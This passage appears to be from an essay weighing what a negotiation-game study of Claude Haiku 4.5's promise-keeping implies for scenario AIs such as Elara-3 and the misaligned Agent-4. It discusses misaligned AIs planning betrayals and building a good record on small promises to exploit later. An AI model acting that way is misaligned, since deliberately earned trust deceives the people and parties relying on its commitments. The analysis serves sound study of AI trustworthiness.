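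Training for helpfulness and honesty probably makes some models keep promises more often than their payoffs alone would justify. In Wyse and colleagues' game, Claude Haiku 4.5 appealed to fairness in 74% of its contract negotiations, compared with 39% for the other models, and kept nearly all its promises. This result is more relevant to Elara-3 than to Agent-4, because a well-trained model's record isn't good evidence about a misaligned one.

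Haiku was also playing against itself. Two copies of a model tend to interpret offers the same way and apply the same standard of fairness, so self-play probably makes agreement look easier than it would be between rivals.

The exact percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to the AIs in the scenario. Many of the models are already old, and newer ones will make fewer careless mistakes but be better at planning a betrayal.

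The influence of payoffs is more likely to carry over to an AI with a lasting goal. In the one-shot games, models broke their promises 19.3% of the time when doing so hurt both themselves and the group, or helped neither. Such an AI would have good reason to avoid these mistakes. Its behavior should follow its incentives more closely, so the conditions for a self-enforcing deal should predict its choices better than they predict the choices of today's agents.

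The benefit of automatic enforcement should also carry over, because it doesn't depend on why an agent wants to cheat. If software transfers a chip as soon as it is due, even a dishonest agent can't withhold it. Transfers of territory in space are harder to automate than transfers of chips on a board, but the parties could automate some early steps, such as exchanges of computing power.

A good record on small promises would be weaker evidence that an AI will keep later agreements if the AI has lasting goals. Such an AI, like Agent-4, would have a reason to build a reputation that it could exploit later. A model that forgets each game when it ends has little reason to do so.
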